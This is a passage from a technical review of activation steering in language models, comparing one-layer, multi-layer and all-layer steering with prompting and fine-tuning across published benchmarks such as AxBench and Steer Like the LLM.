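Cao and colleagues used the pattern to design a steering method, MEGA, which changes a window of middle and late layers. It builds on SAKE, an earlier method that changes only the last layer. Both learn a map from activations for the old fact to activations for the new one, and apply it only when a detector classifies the prompt as relevant. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 120 edits per dataset. CounterFact tests the edited fact itself, and Popular tests whether its consequences change too.

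| Dataset and model | ROME, one MLP | SAKE, last layer | MEGA, window |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT2-XL | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CounterFact, Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Popular, GPT2-XL | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Popular, Llama-2-7B | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

ROME's low scores on CounterFact come mostly from prompts that cast doubt on the new fact, such as "Really? But I am pretty sure". Without those prompts, ROME scored close to the other two. The window scores at most 0.04 higher than the last layer, and Cao and colleagues report the best-performing window for each dataset and model, which favours MEGA.

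In additional tests of MEGA on GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the exact window seemed unimportant as long as it avoided the early layers. On CounterFact, MEGA scored 0.28 when it steered layers 0 to 16, 0.95 with layers 20 to 36, the window that the analysis had suggested, and 0.96 with the last layers, 31 to 47.

Steering a single layer worked better at later layers, scoring 0.25 at layer 15, 0.38 at layer 20, 0.55 at layer 25 and 0.81 at layer 30. Steering all of layers 0 to 25 scored 0.60, only slightly more than layer 25 alone. The single-layer tests stopped at layer 30, but SAKE scored 0.93 at the last layer, which suggests that changing one late layer can work nearly as well as changing a wide range of layers for this kind of edit.

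### Sweeps and ways to shorten them

A layer sweep on held-out data doesn't require a theory about where a model stores information, and its main drawback is the computation it takes. Testing 32 layers at five strengths on 200 multiple-choice questions takes 32,000 forward passes, and testing written answers takes far more because the model needs one pass for every token it writes. The layer that scores best also needs a retest on fresh examples.

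One way to save computation is to compare the layers before steering anything. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, choose the layer where activations for the wanted and unwanted behaviour are furthest apart relative to their spread:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2}{\sum_i \sigma_{+,i}^2 + \sum_i \sigma_{-,i}^2}$$

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two behaviours, and the sums add up the variance of every coordinate. If activations had only one coordinate, S would equal half the square of the discriminability index d′. The rule takes little compute, but it has the same weakness as tracing, because a layer where the two behaviours are easy to tell apart is not necessarily the layer where adding a vector changes the output most. Braun and colleagues found that d′ predicts which datasets steer well at one fixed layer, but this doesn't establish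 that it predicts which layer to use.

*CogSteer* (Wang, Pan et al., 2024) shortens the sweep by searching only the middle third of the model's layers. The researchers compared activations in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B with eye-movement records, such as how long readers look at each word, and the correlation peaked in the middle third. In a 32-layer model, this rule leaves 11 layers to test on validation data.

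The eye-movement data are weak evidence for the rule, because a layer whose activations track reading times may not be a good place to intervene. The best layer on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, always fell in the middle third, but this doesn't support the rule either, because the method searched only there. The toxicity experiments are more informative because they covered every layer. In Llama-2-7B, the middle layers were clearly better than the late ones. But in GPT-2, seven of the first eight layers also made the output more toxic than an all-layer change did, and in Mistral-7B, layers 23 and 32 were slightly better than the chosen layer at reducing toxicity. The middle third is a sensible place to start looking, but searching only there can miss the best layer.

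CogSteer mostly trains a small added module, called an adapter, in the chosen layer. On the GLUE test sets, one adapter beat adapters in every layer by an average of 5.9 points in Mistral-7B and 1.8 in Llama-2-7B, but lost by 1.3 in GPT-2 Large. I would not read much into the Mistral result, because on RTE, a task with two possible answers, the all-layer version scored 52.3 percent while the one-layer version scored 81.0. A score so close to guessing looks more like a bad training run than a limit of changing every layer. In Llama-2-7B, the all-layer version was better on the three tasks with the most training data.

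### A different layer for each input

All these methods choose one layer for a whole task. Tan and colleagues' layer sweeps left open whether individual inputs within a dataset need different layers. Gadgil and colleagues first show that inputs can need different layers, using a tiny artificial model with four possible input tokens. Its second layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so part of a vector added before that step can disappear for one token and take full effect for another. The table shows how strongly the model displays the wanted behaviour.

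| Input | No steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Token 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Token 4 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For each token, changing one layer raises the score and changing the other lowers it, so using the same layer for every input lowers the score on half of them. The researchers chose the numbers to produce this result, so the example proves only that this can happen.

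They then looked for the same effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using 13 of the multiple-choice datasets from Tan and colleagues. For each input, they used the known answer to find the layer with the highest steerability. Steering each input at that layer raised average steerability by 55 percent in Llama and 86 percent in Qwen, compared with steering every input at the best fixed layer. The best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

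Nobody has the known answer when using the model, so their method, Where to Steer, predicts the layer from the prompt:

1. For each training question, try every layer and record the best one.
2. Turn the question into a vector with a separate embedding model.
3. Train a small network to predict the best layer from that vector.
4. For a new question, add the steering vector at the predicted layer.

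The sweep takes no more compute than choosing a fixed layer, which also requires trying every layer on every training question. The small network takes about a second to train.

Gadgil and colleagues tested this with CAA and with L2S (Learn to Steer), which computes a different vector for each input. They also tested a newer, larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed → predicted layer | Inputs that move the right way (%), fixed → predicted layer |
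|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 1.26 → 1.50 | 75.4 → 84.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, L2S | 2.10 → 2.36 | 89.9 → 91.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, CAA | 1.49 → 1.68 | 83.3 → 85.4 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, L2S | 1.89 → 2.07 | 87.5 → 91.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, CAA | 0.23 → 0.99 | 52.4 → 78.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, L2S | 0.87 → 0.98 | 77.5 → 79.5 |

With CAA, using the predicted layer raised steerability by 19 percent in Llama and 12 percent in Qwen-1.5. These gains were about a third and a seventh, respectively, of those from using the known best layer. L2S at a fixed layer beat CAA at a predicted one, so in these two older models, adapting the vector to the input helped more than changing the layer.

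Anti-steerable inputs also occur in newer, larger models. On Qwen3-32B, CAA at the best fixed layer failed to move almost half of the inputs in the intended direction. Predicting the layer helped a great deal, but more than a fifth of the inputs still failed.

The gains also held when the researchers added lines to the prompt for or against the behaviour. The share of inputs for which steering worked in the intended direction improved less on written answers. With CAA in Llama-2, it rose from 63.8 to 64.7 percent for truthfulness and from 47.7 to 55.9 percent for safety.

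Nelwan and Wicaksono's *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) questions what such a predictor learns. They steered Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B on yes/no questions about personality traits, changing three layers at a time. One version ranked the layers separately for each prompt. A much simpler control only predicted whether the wanted answer was "Yes" or "No" and used one fixed set of three layers for each. The control did as well as the per-prompt ranking or better in 19 of 24 comparisons.

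Most of the benefit may therefore come from knowing which answer to push towards, which fits the bias towards particular answers that Tan and colleagues found. Knowing the answer can't be the whole explanation, because the best layers for one input worked better on that input than layers borrowed from another input with the same wanted answer. But the predictor apparently captures little of this input-specific information. The control also has no obvious equivalent for open-ended writing, and on a yes/no question, a classifier that already knows the wanted answer could simply give it.

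### From one layer to several

Gadgil and colleagues also tried steering at the two or three layers their predictor ranked highest. The result on the multiple-choice datasets depended on the steering vector.

| Steerability | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, CAA | 1.68 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, L2S | 2.36 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
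| Qwen-1.5-14B, L2S | 2.07 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

Changing a second layer helped CAA but roughly halved the effect of L2S. Even for CAA, the share of inputs that moved in the intended direction rose by less than one percentage point with two layers and fell with three. On written answers, changing more layers usually helped, with exceptions such as safety with CAA in Llama-2.

Nelwan and Wicaksono studied the number of layers more systematically. The table shows the average probability (in percent) of the wanted answer across their six traits. "Same layers" means every input uses the layers chosen by an earlier method, LayerNavigator. "Predicted layers" means the choice of layers depends on the prompt.

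| Layers steered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, same layers | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, predicted layers | 77.6 | 87.0 | 91.8 | 94.2 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, same layers | 86.8 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 86.8 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, predicted layers | 86.8 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 90.0 |

In both models, changing one well-chosen layer gave a little over half the gain of changing three. In Llama-3, it did slightly better than changing the same three layers for every input.

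A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers. The researchers tried all of them for every input, using the known answers, to find the highest score that any choice of three layers could reach. Taking the three layers with the largest individual effects came within 2.6 percentage points of that score in every case, and usually within one, so there is little need to search for special combinations.

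Predicting the layers without knowing the answers is harder. On inputs where the unsteered model was not already almost certain of the wanted answer, the predictor achieved 93 percent of the exhaustive search's gain in Llama-3 and 66 percent in Aya. The Aya figure is uncertain (95 percent interval, 51 to 78 percent) because only 120 of Aya's test inputs had room to improve.

Combinations matter little because the useful layers are largely interchangeable. They lie close together in the middle of the model, and their steering vectors have average cosine similarities of 0.65 in Llama-3 and 0.61 in Aya. In a third of Llama's best sets and 61 percent of Aya's, one of the three layers was very early and had almost no effect, so two layers would have done just as well.

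If the vectors are similar, adding three of them may do much the same as adding one at a higher strength. In the table above, every layer gets its vector at full strength, so changing three layers also means about three times as much steering. A fair test would compare three layers with one layer at triple strength, or divide a fixed total among the layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono also used a schedule that reduces the strength at each layer as layers are added, but the total still grows.

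Steering more layers can do harm. For one trait in Llama-3, steering the layer with the largest average effect raised the probability of the wanted answer from 81.7 percent without steering to 89.2 percent. Steering the three layers with the largest average effects lowered it to 73.6 percent.

### From one layer to all of them

First-Order Steering takes its vectors from fine-tuning. Kunda and colleagues train a LoRA adapter for a behaviour, multiply its weight changes by a number s, and ask how the activations h begin to change as s rises from zero:

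$$h(s) \approx h(0) + s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}$$

The derivative gives a direction for each prompt, and the steering vector is the average derivative over many prompts. With only two prompts, whose derivatives were (0.4, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.1), the vector would be (0.5, 0).

The researchers tested three styles, alone and in combination: heavy use of analogies, bullet points, and ornate language. They measured adherence, the percentage of outputs in which a classifier detected each style the steering was meant to produce. With one steered layer, their vectors averaged 46.4 percent across three models, compared with 27.4 percent for CAA. The table shows how the results changed when they steered all layers instead of one.

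| Model | Analogies | Bullet points | Ornate language | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.2 → 66.0 | 74.2 → 89.8 | 77.8 → 87.8 | 64.7 → 81.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.5 → 0.3 | 60.1 → 56.9 | 35.4 → 45.6 | 32.0 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6 → 0.3 | 63.5 → 64.7 | 47.5 → 41.2 | 42.5 → 35.4 |

Qwen improved on every style. Gemma's small gain could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap for each style. About three quarters of Mistral's loss comes from analogies, which almost disappeared.

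The one-layer and all-layer tests use different vectors as well as different numbers of layers. For the one-layer test, Kunda and colleagues trained the final version of the adapters at the chosen layer, while the all-layer test used adapters trained throughout the model.

Applying the trained weight changes directly in every layer gave mean adherence of 92.4 percent in Qwen, 68.5 percent in Gemma and 78.9 percent in Mistral. So Mistral responds well to a change in all its layers if that change can depend on the input. Replacing the weight changes with fixed vectors lost much of the effect. Each vector only approximates the weight change, and the errors can build up when every layer has one.

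Steering every layer doesn't mean steering them equally. To measure how evenly the steering is spread, Kunda and colleagues take each layer's share p of the total squared length of the vectors and compute an effective number of layers:

$$P = \frac{1}{\sum_{\ell} p_{\ell}^2}$$

Ten equal vectors give P = 10, while two layers with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.2. P averaged 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma, so a few layers received most of the steering in Qwen, where all-layer steering worked best. But three models are too few to show that concentration helps, and Mistral did worse than Gemma even though its steering was more concentrated.

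### How the next layer can cancel a change

Results may vary so much partly because layers react to one another. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the cosine similarity for adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. For example, if one layer adds (1, 0) and the next adds (−0.2, 0.98), the cosine similarity is −0.2 and the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first added.

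The five families are Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern. It develops during pretraining, is strongest in the first two thirds of a model, and mostly involves adjacent layers.

Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up and down to check that the next layer responds to it. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something similar to what was missing, especially early in the model. This may help explain why Lad and colleagues could delete most single layers without ruining a model, though their GPT-2 models lack the usual cancelling pattern.

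The cancelling is selective. For small changes, the researchers approximate the next layer by a matrix and find directions in which it simply multiplies a change by a number λ. A change Δ in such a direction becomes

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1 + \lambda)\,\Delta$$

At λ = −1 the next layer removes the change completely, at λ = 0 it leaves the change alone, and at λ = 0.5 it increases the change by half. For example, if a steering vector has a component of 2 in each of three directions, with λ equal to −1, 0 and 0.5, the components after the next layer are 0, 2 and 3. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the λ values for the main directions of the first layer's output clustered around −1, with a smaller cluster near 0.5.

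A steering vector can therefore lose part of its effect immediately, and how much it loses depends on its direction, the layer and the model. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this loss is why some steering needs very high strengths. They found that the next layer's ability to compensate starts to weaken once the previous layer's contribution is more than doubled. They did not steer any models, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

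Adding vectors at several neighbouring layers could plausibly help in one experiment by replacing what each next layer removes, and hurt in another by overshooting in directions that the next layer reinforces. But the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families all show the cancelling pattern, so this pattern alone can't explain why Qwen gained from all-layer steering and Mistral lost. It also can't explain why early layers were such poor places to edit facts in GPT2-XL, because GPT-2 models don't have it.

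All of this happens while the model processes a single token. These experiments don't address the separate question of whether a steered model can return to its normal behaviour partway through an answer.

Patrawala and colleagues propose steering in directions that the next layer leaves unchanged. The same calculation could help to choose a layer, by identifying where the next layer would preserve most of a given vector. It would not cover the layers after that, so the chosen layer would still need a test on real outputs.

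## Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Even at a well-chosen layer, a change has to work well compared with the usual ways of altering a model's behaviour, which are a better prompt and further training. The third premise in the case for changing one layer is that it works nearly as well as changing more of the model. If a one-layer vector falls short, the layer may lack the capacity for any change there to do the job, so the only remedy is to change more layers. If the layer has the capacity but the vector is poorly chosen, a better vector at the same layer would be enough.

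### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering directly with prompting and fine-tuning. The task is to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. The concepts come from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, with 500 for each of four layers (10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B, 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B).

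Each concept had 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them to express the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote the other half without it. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. The steering methods changed the residual stream at one layer. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one that worked best on five instructions, and scored it on five others.

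Another language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

A relevant, fluent answer that includes the concept only weakly has c = 1, r = 2 and f = 2, so it scores 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so an answer that ignores the concept scores 0 even if r = 2 and f = 2. An ordinary average would give that answer 1.33.

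| Method | Type | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | fine-tuning | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | one-layer steering, trained | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
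| Difference in means | one-layer steering, untrained | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | one-layer steering | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Supervised steering vector | one-layer steering, trained | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

(LoReFT trains low-rank changes to activations instead of weights. The scores for full fine-tuning cover only 20 concepts.)

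Prompting came first on average, fine-tuning second and one-layer steering last. An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so the mean of 0.239 for steering with a difference in means implies that at least 76 percent of those answers got a zero on at least one rating. With prompting on the 9B model, at least half of the answers had no zero ratings.

A vector can detect a concept well even when adding it steers the model poorly. Wu and colleagues also used these vectors to detect which texts express a concept, and the difference in means did best of all the methods, scoring 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

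ReFT-r1 adds a vector at the same layer, but the vector is trained to make the model more likely to write the example answers and to detect the concept. Its mean score is more than twice that of the difference in means, so much of the shortfall comes from using an untrained vector rather than from changing only one layer.

The supervised steering vector from Wu and colleagues is an apparent exception. It scored almost nothing despite being trained, probably because of how they trained and applied it. *Steer Like the LLM* later trained a fixed vector with nearly the same objective on the two layer-20 sets, and it scored 0.504 on the 2B model and 0.633 on the 9B model, compared with 0.001 and 0.024 for Wu and colleagues' vector.

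AxBench may also underestimate one-layer steering somewhat. Wu and colleagues chose these four layers because sparse autoencoders already existed for them, and did not test others. In both models, difference-in-means steering did about twice as well at the earlier layer as at the later one, while prompting did equally well on both sets of concepts, so an untested layer may work even better. However, prompting improved greatly with model size, from about 0.7 to almost 1.1, while ReFT-r1 did not improve. Both Gemma models are small and old, and newer models follow instructions better, so prompting's lead may have grown.

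### Training a vector to imitate a prompt

*Steer Like the LLM* tries to close the gap with prompting by making steering imitate how a prompt changes activations. The researchers take an answer that the model wrote with a steering prompt and run it through the model twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference in the activations at each token is the effect of the prompt. This effect was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

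The method, called Prompt Steering Replacement or PSR, therefore computes a separate strength for each token from that token's own activation:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)\,z$$

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b determine how strongly to add it. If w·x + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, 3αz is added at the first token and nothing at the second. One version learns w, b and z by matching the activations that the prompt produced in the steered layer and all later ones. Another instead maximises the likelihood of the answer. The researchers trained both versions at one layer and at all layers together, and did the same with a constant vector added equally to every token.

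The table gives AxBench scores on the two layer-20 sets, where prompting scored 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.075 on the 9B model.

| Method | 2B, one layer | 2B, all layers | 9B, one layer | 9B, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, matching activations | 0.367 | 0.871 | 0.900 | 1.120 |
| PSR, likelihood | 0.618 | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.827 |
| Constant vector, matching activations | 0.311 | 0.783 | 0.903 | 1.053 |
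| Constant vector, likelihood | 0.504 | 0.792 | 0.633 | 0.757 |

Steering can now beat prompting on this benchmark, but only all-layer PSR with matched activations did so on both the 2B and 9B models. No one-layer version beat prompting on either model. All four one-layer versions beat LoRA's score of 0.602 on the 9B model, but none reached its score of 0.641 on the 2B model.

Across the methods tested, changing one layer achieved 80 to 86 percent of the all-layer score on the 9B model and 40 to 90 percent on the 2B model. The training objective that worked best at one layer also differed between the two models, so the best figure in each column slightly overstates performance.

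At one layer of the 9B model, a constant vector scored 0.903, nearly three times the 0.322 scored by a difference in means. Both methods add a single fixed vector, so they differ only in which vector they add.

Unlike AxBench, a second test compares methods at equal coherence. The researchers steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. A judge model rated how strongly the answers showed the trait and how coherent they were. The researchers then adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones. The table shows the trait score, out of 100, at that strength. Both PSR columns use matched activations.

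| Model | Difference in means, one layer | PSR, one layer | PSR, all layers | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 66.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 74.7 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Steering one layer does clearly worse here, even with a trained vector. But when the researchers let coherence fall to 80 out of 100, one-layer PSR reached 91.1, 98.8 and 83.3. One layer could produce nearly the full effect in the two Llama models, but with a loss of quality that all-layer steering and prompting avoided. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that intended effects and side effects tend to increase together as steering gets stronger.

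Formatting instructions, such as answering in a certain number of sections, were harder to imitate. Four models followed an average of 61.6 percent of them with the likelihood version of PSR at one layer and 67.7 percent with it at all layers. They followed 71.7 percent with prompting and 29.7 percent with the earlier vectors of Stolfo and colleagues. Part of the remaining gap with prompting arises because five of the twelve instruction types take an argument, such as the number of sections, which a vector for "write in sections" can't specify.

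PSR is also less of an alternative to prompting than it appears from the scores, because it needs training examples in which a prompt produced the intended behaviour. It can outperform that prompt, partly because the researchers can remove failed examples before training. It has no obvious use for a behaviour that no prompt produces.

### Better vectors without training for the concept

Sparse autoencoders did badly in AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this was partly because of the feature labels. A language model writes each label by describing what the texts that activate a feature have in common. If the description is wrong, a vector for one concept is scored on how well it produces another.

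Jørgensen and Hansen label features with tags from Stack Exchange posts. A feature that is active in posts tagged "baseball", and seldom in others, gets the label "baseball". They drop features that seem to have little influence on the output and keep the 50 best matches. To steer, they hold a feature's activation at a high value in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, either 17 or 32. They choose the strength for each feature on one set of instructions and score it on another.

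For topics from several of the forums, the scores came close to LoRA's in AxBench but stayed below those of prompting. Randomly chosen features with their original labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported. The researchers had set up their method on layer 32 alone, so tuning does not explain the improvement at layer 17.

The comparison with LoRA is less direct than it sounds, because AxBench fixes the concept first and tests whether each method can produce it, while this procedure starts from the features and keeps the concepts that they match well. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so the new labels were probably easier. But on the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed, and easier labels explain that less well. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage"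 and see more use for it in research than in products.

Anthropic reported in November 2026 that the output vectors of single neurons steer about as well as trained methods. A neuron's output vector is its column in the last matrix of an MLP, the same kind of column that Astra edited to stop Qwen's loops. It needs no training because it is already part of the model. If this result holds widely, the weak results for the difference in means are due more to that method than to any general need for training. However, the right neuron still has to be found, and even Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 86,000 neurons to search.

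### Fine-tuning on the data behind a steering vector

Fine-tuning usually uses more data than steering. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, removed that advantage by fine-tuning models on the same examples they used to compute steering vectors. They aimed for more refusals of harmful requests, more truthful answers and shorter reasoning. Their own method turns steering vectors into small weight edits in attention heads and MLP neurons throughout the model, so it is not a one-layer method.

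Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more harmful requests, but they often refused harmless ones too, and their accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped sharply, especially for Mistral-7B. It also made answers modestly more truthful, but again lowered accuracy somewhat. It shortened reasoning about as much as activation steering did. Rank-1 LoRA changed very little in any of the three settings.

These results show that fine-tuning can lose its advantage over steering when there are few examples, but the set-up put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned only on examples of the wanted behaviour, while a steering vector also uses examples of the unwanted one. Having few examples doesn't always favour steering. In AxBench, LoRA scored more than twice as high as the difference in means with only 72 positive examples per concept.

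*Steer2Edit* also tests one-layer methods. On Mistral-7B, CAA at a layer one third of the way up balanced refusals and general accuracy about as well as the many-layer edits did. The same method had almost no effect on reasoning length in either model tested. The weight edits for refusals fall mainly on a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length fall mainly on MLP neurons across many layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning length is too widely distributed for one-layer methods to control.

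That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The tests covered only two one-layer methods, CAA and a trained method called ODESteer, both at the same fixed layer. Hase and colleagues' work on facts also gives reason to doubt that examining a model's internals can show where a change will work. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, editing a single layer removed much of the looping that is one cause of long reasoning.

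Another test applied AlphaEdit, a method designed for changing facts, to one MLP of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The average refusal rate for harmful requests barely changed, from 49.9 to 50.3 percent, while the many-layer edits raised it to 88.2 percent and lowered general accuracy from 35.5 to 28.0 percent. AlphaEdit also blocks any change that would affect the model on ordinary inputs, so its small effect on refusals may be due to editing only one layer, to that restriction, or to both.

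### What one trained layer can do

Training a single layer with everything else frozen is the most direct way to measure its capacity. In *Rethinking PEFT in LLMs*, a master's project at the University of Hamburg, Pan (2025) trained an adapter in one layer of three older models and compared it with adapters in every layer and in the last layer only. Pan also co-wrote CogSteer, and the one-layer and all-layer averages on GLUE differ by the same amounts as in that paper, so the project does not independently confirm its results.

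In its full table, the one-layer adapters' small lead in Llama-2-7B comes from RTE and WNLI, the two tasks with the smallest validation sets. Without them, the all-layer adapters are ahead by 1.8 points. Adapting one well-chosen layer therefore works nearly as well as adapting all of them here, but the evidence that it works better comes from the tasks where training is least stable. The choice of layer mattered much more, with adapters in the last layer scoring 10 to 12 points below those in the chosen middle layer in all three models.

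Training one layer took 39 to 69 percent as long as training all of them and updated about 3 percent as many parameters. Training time fell less than the parameter count because the model still has to process every example in full. Pan doesn't say whether the times include the search, which trains an adapter in each candidate layer on a small part of the data.

*Dominant-Layer ZO* reports a stronger result for training that uses only forward passes. Across several model families, tuning the best single layer matched or exceeded tuning the whole model with the same method, and an analysis of activations could identify that layer before training. But the gradient estimates in this kind of training tend to get noisier as the number of weights grows, so part of the advantage may come from training fewer weights. The result therefore doesn't show that tuning one layer would match ordinary full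 fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at problems more likely, has produced the most striking results with small changes. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii and colleagues trained only steering vectors this way and recovered the maths performance of models in which reinforcement learning had changed all the weights. This is not a one-layer result, because the method trains one vector for each layer, as *Label-free steering* (2026) makes clear in extending it to problems without known answers. In a model of Llama-2-7B's size, that would be 32 vectors with 131,072 numbers in total, a tiny part of the model.

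Sinii and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning skills the model already has. If so, a small change could be enough, because it might only need to remove what keeps the model from using those skills. They caution that other tasks may need more capacity than steering vectors offer.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, which also used reinforcement learning, addresses the one-layer question more directly. It found that vectors trained alone at different layers performed about equally well. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained whole layers one at a time and found that a single layer can recover most of the gains of reinforcement learning on all parameters. The gains were concentrated in certain middle layers. This is the best support so far for the third premise in language models, but someone has to find one of those layers first.

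The clearest case in which updating one layer works as well as updating the whole model comes from robotics. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Its results may not carry over to models that write text.

Their main model, π0.5, has 18 layers that process images and language and another 18, the action expert, that produce movements. The researchers trained each of the 36 layers alone on five simulated tasks. Training any one of several late layers in the action expert worked nearly as well as training all the layers together, and training only layer 14 worked better on three tasks. The language layers were less dependable. On one task, the final success rate ranged from 49 to 93 percent depending on which language layer they trained,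 but only from 88 to 95 percent across the action layers.

They then trained layer 14 for three tasks on a real arm. Each figure is the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Training | Putting scissors in a box | Inserting a screw | Cutting open a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 14 | 21 | 13 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, layer 14 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, all layers | 30 | 30 | 30 |

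Jia and colleagues chose the layer in simulation, so the real tasks are a fair test of that choice. But both methods scored perfectly, so we can't tell which is better. After 30 successes in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, and harder tasks might reveal a difference. Jia and colleagues also trained two small helper networks alongside the model, one to adjust its proposed movements and one to choose among them. These networks don't explain all of the improvement, because in simulation the one-layer model also improved on all five tasks when it ran without them.

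Training one layer is still a much larger change than adding one vector. Layer 14 has 23.6 million weights, about 1 percent of those that full training changed, while a steering vector at that layer would have 1,024 numbers. Successes with whole layers show that a layer can have enough capacity, but not that any fixed vector could use it. The evidence that one could comes from the trained vectors on AxBench, the best of which came within about 9 percent of prompting.

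### Data, compute, reversibility and access

The methods also differ in what they require. The figures for data are examples from the studies above, not minimum requirements.

| Method | Data | Compute to set up | How to undo it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none, or a few examples | almost none | delete the text | text input |
| Untrained vector, one layer | about 150 contrasting pairs | forward passes, plus a layer sweep | stop adding it | activations |
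| Trained vector, one layer | 72 to 144 texts per concept | short training for each behaviour | stop adding it | activations and gradients |
| Trained weights, one layer | a task dataset | less than training all layers, plus a search | restore one layer | weights |
| LoRA in all layers | a task dataset | training through the whole model | remove the additions | weights |
| Full fine-tuning | a task dataset | the most memory and time | reload the original model | weights |

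The choice often depends on access, since most people use the strongest models through a company's interface and can change only the prompt. People who run an open-weight model can switch a steering vector on for one request and off for the next, and unlike a prompt, it adds no text to the input. Sun and colleagues point out that changing activations interferes with software for serving models quickly, which is built for the standard sequence of computations. Editing the weights avoids this problem.

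Prompting and steering can be combined. In the formatting tests of *Steer Like the LLM*, adding one-layer PSR to the written instruction raised the share of instructions followed from 71.7 to 87.9 percent, averaged over the four models, compared with 84.7 percent for the all-layer version. Average coherence fell from 87.4 to 84.2, with the largest drop, six points, in Mistral-7B.

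## Side effects

The fourth premise in the case for one-layer changes is that changing less of a model does less damage. A fair test must compare methods that achieve a similar effect, and it must check for many kinds of damage. A vector that leaves the prose fluent may still make the model worse at maths or more willing to help with a harmful request.

### How SteerScope measures damage

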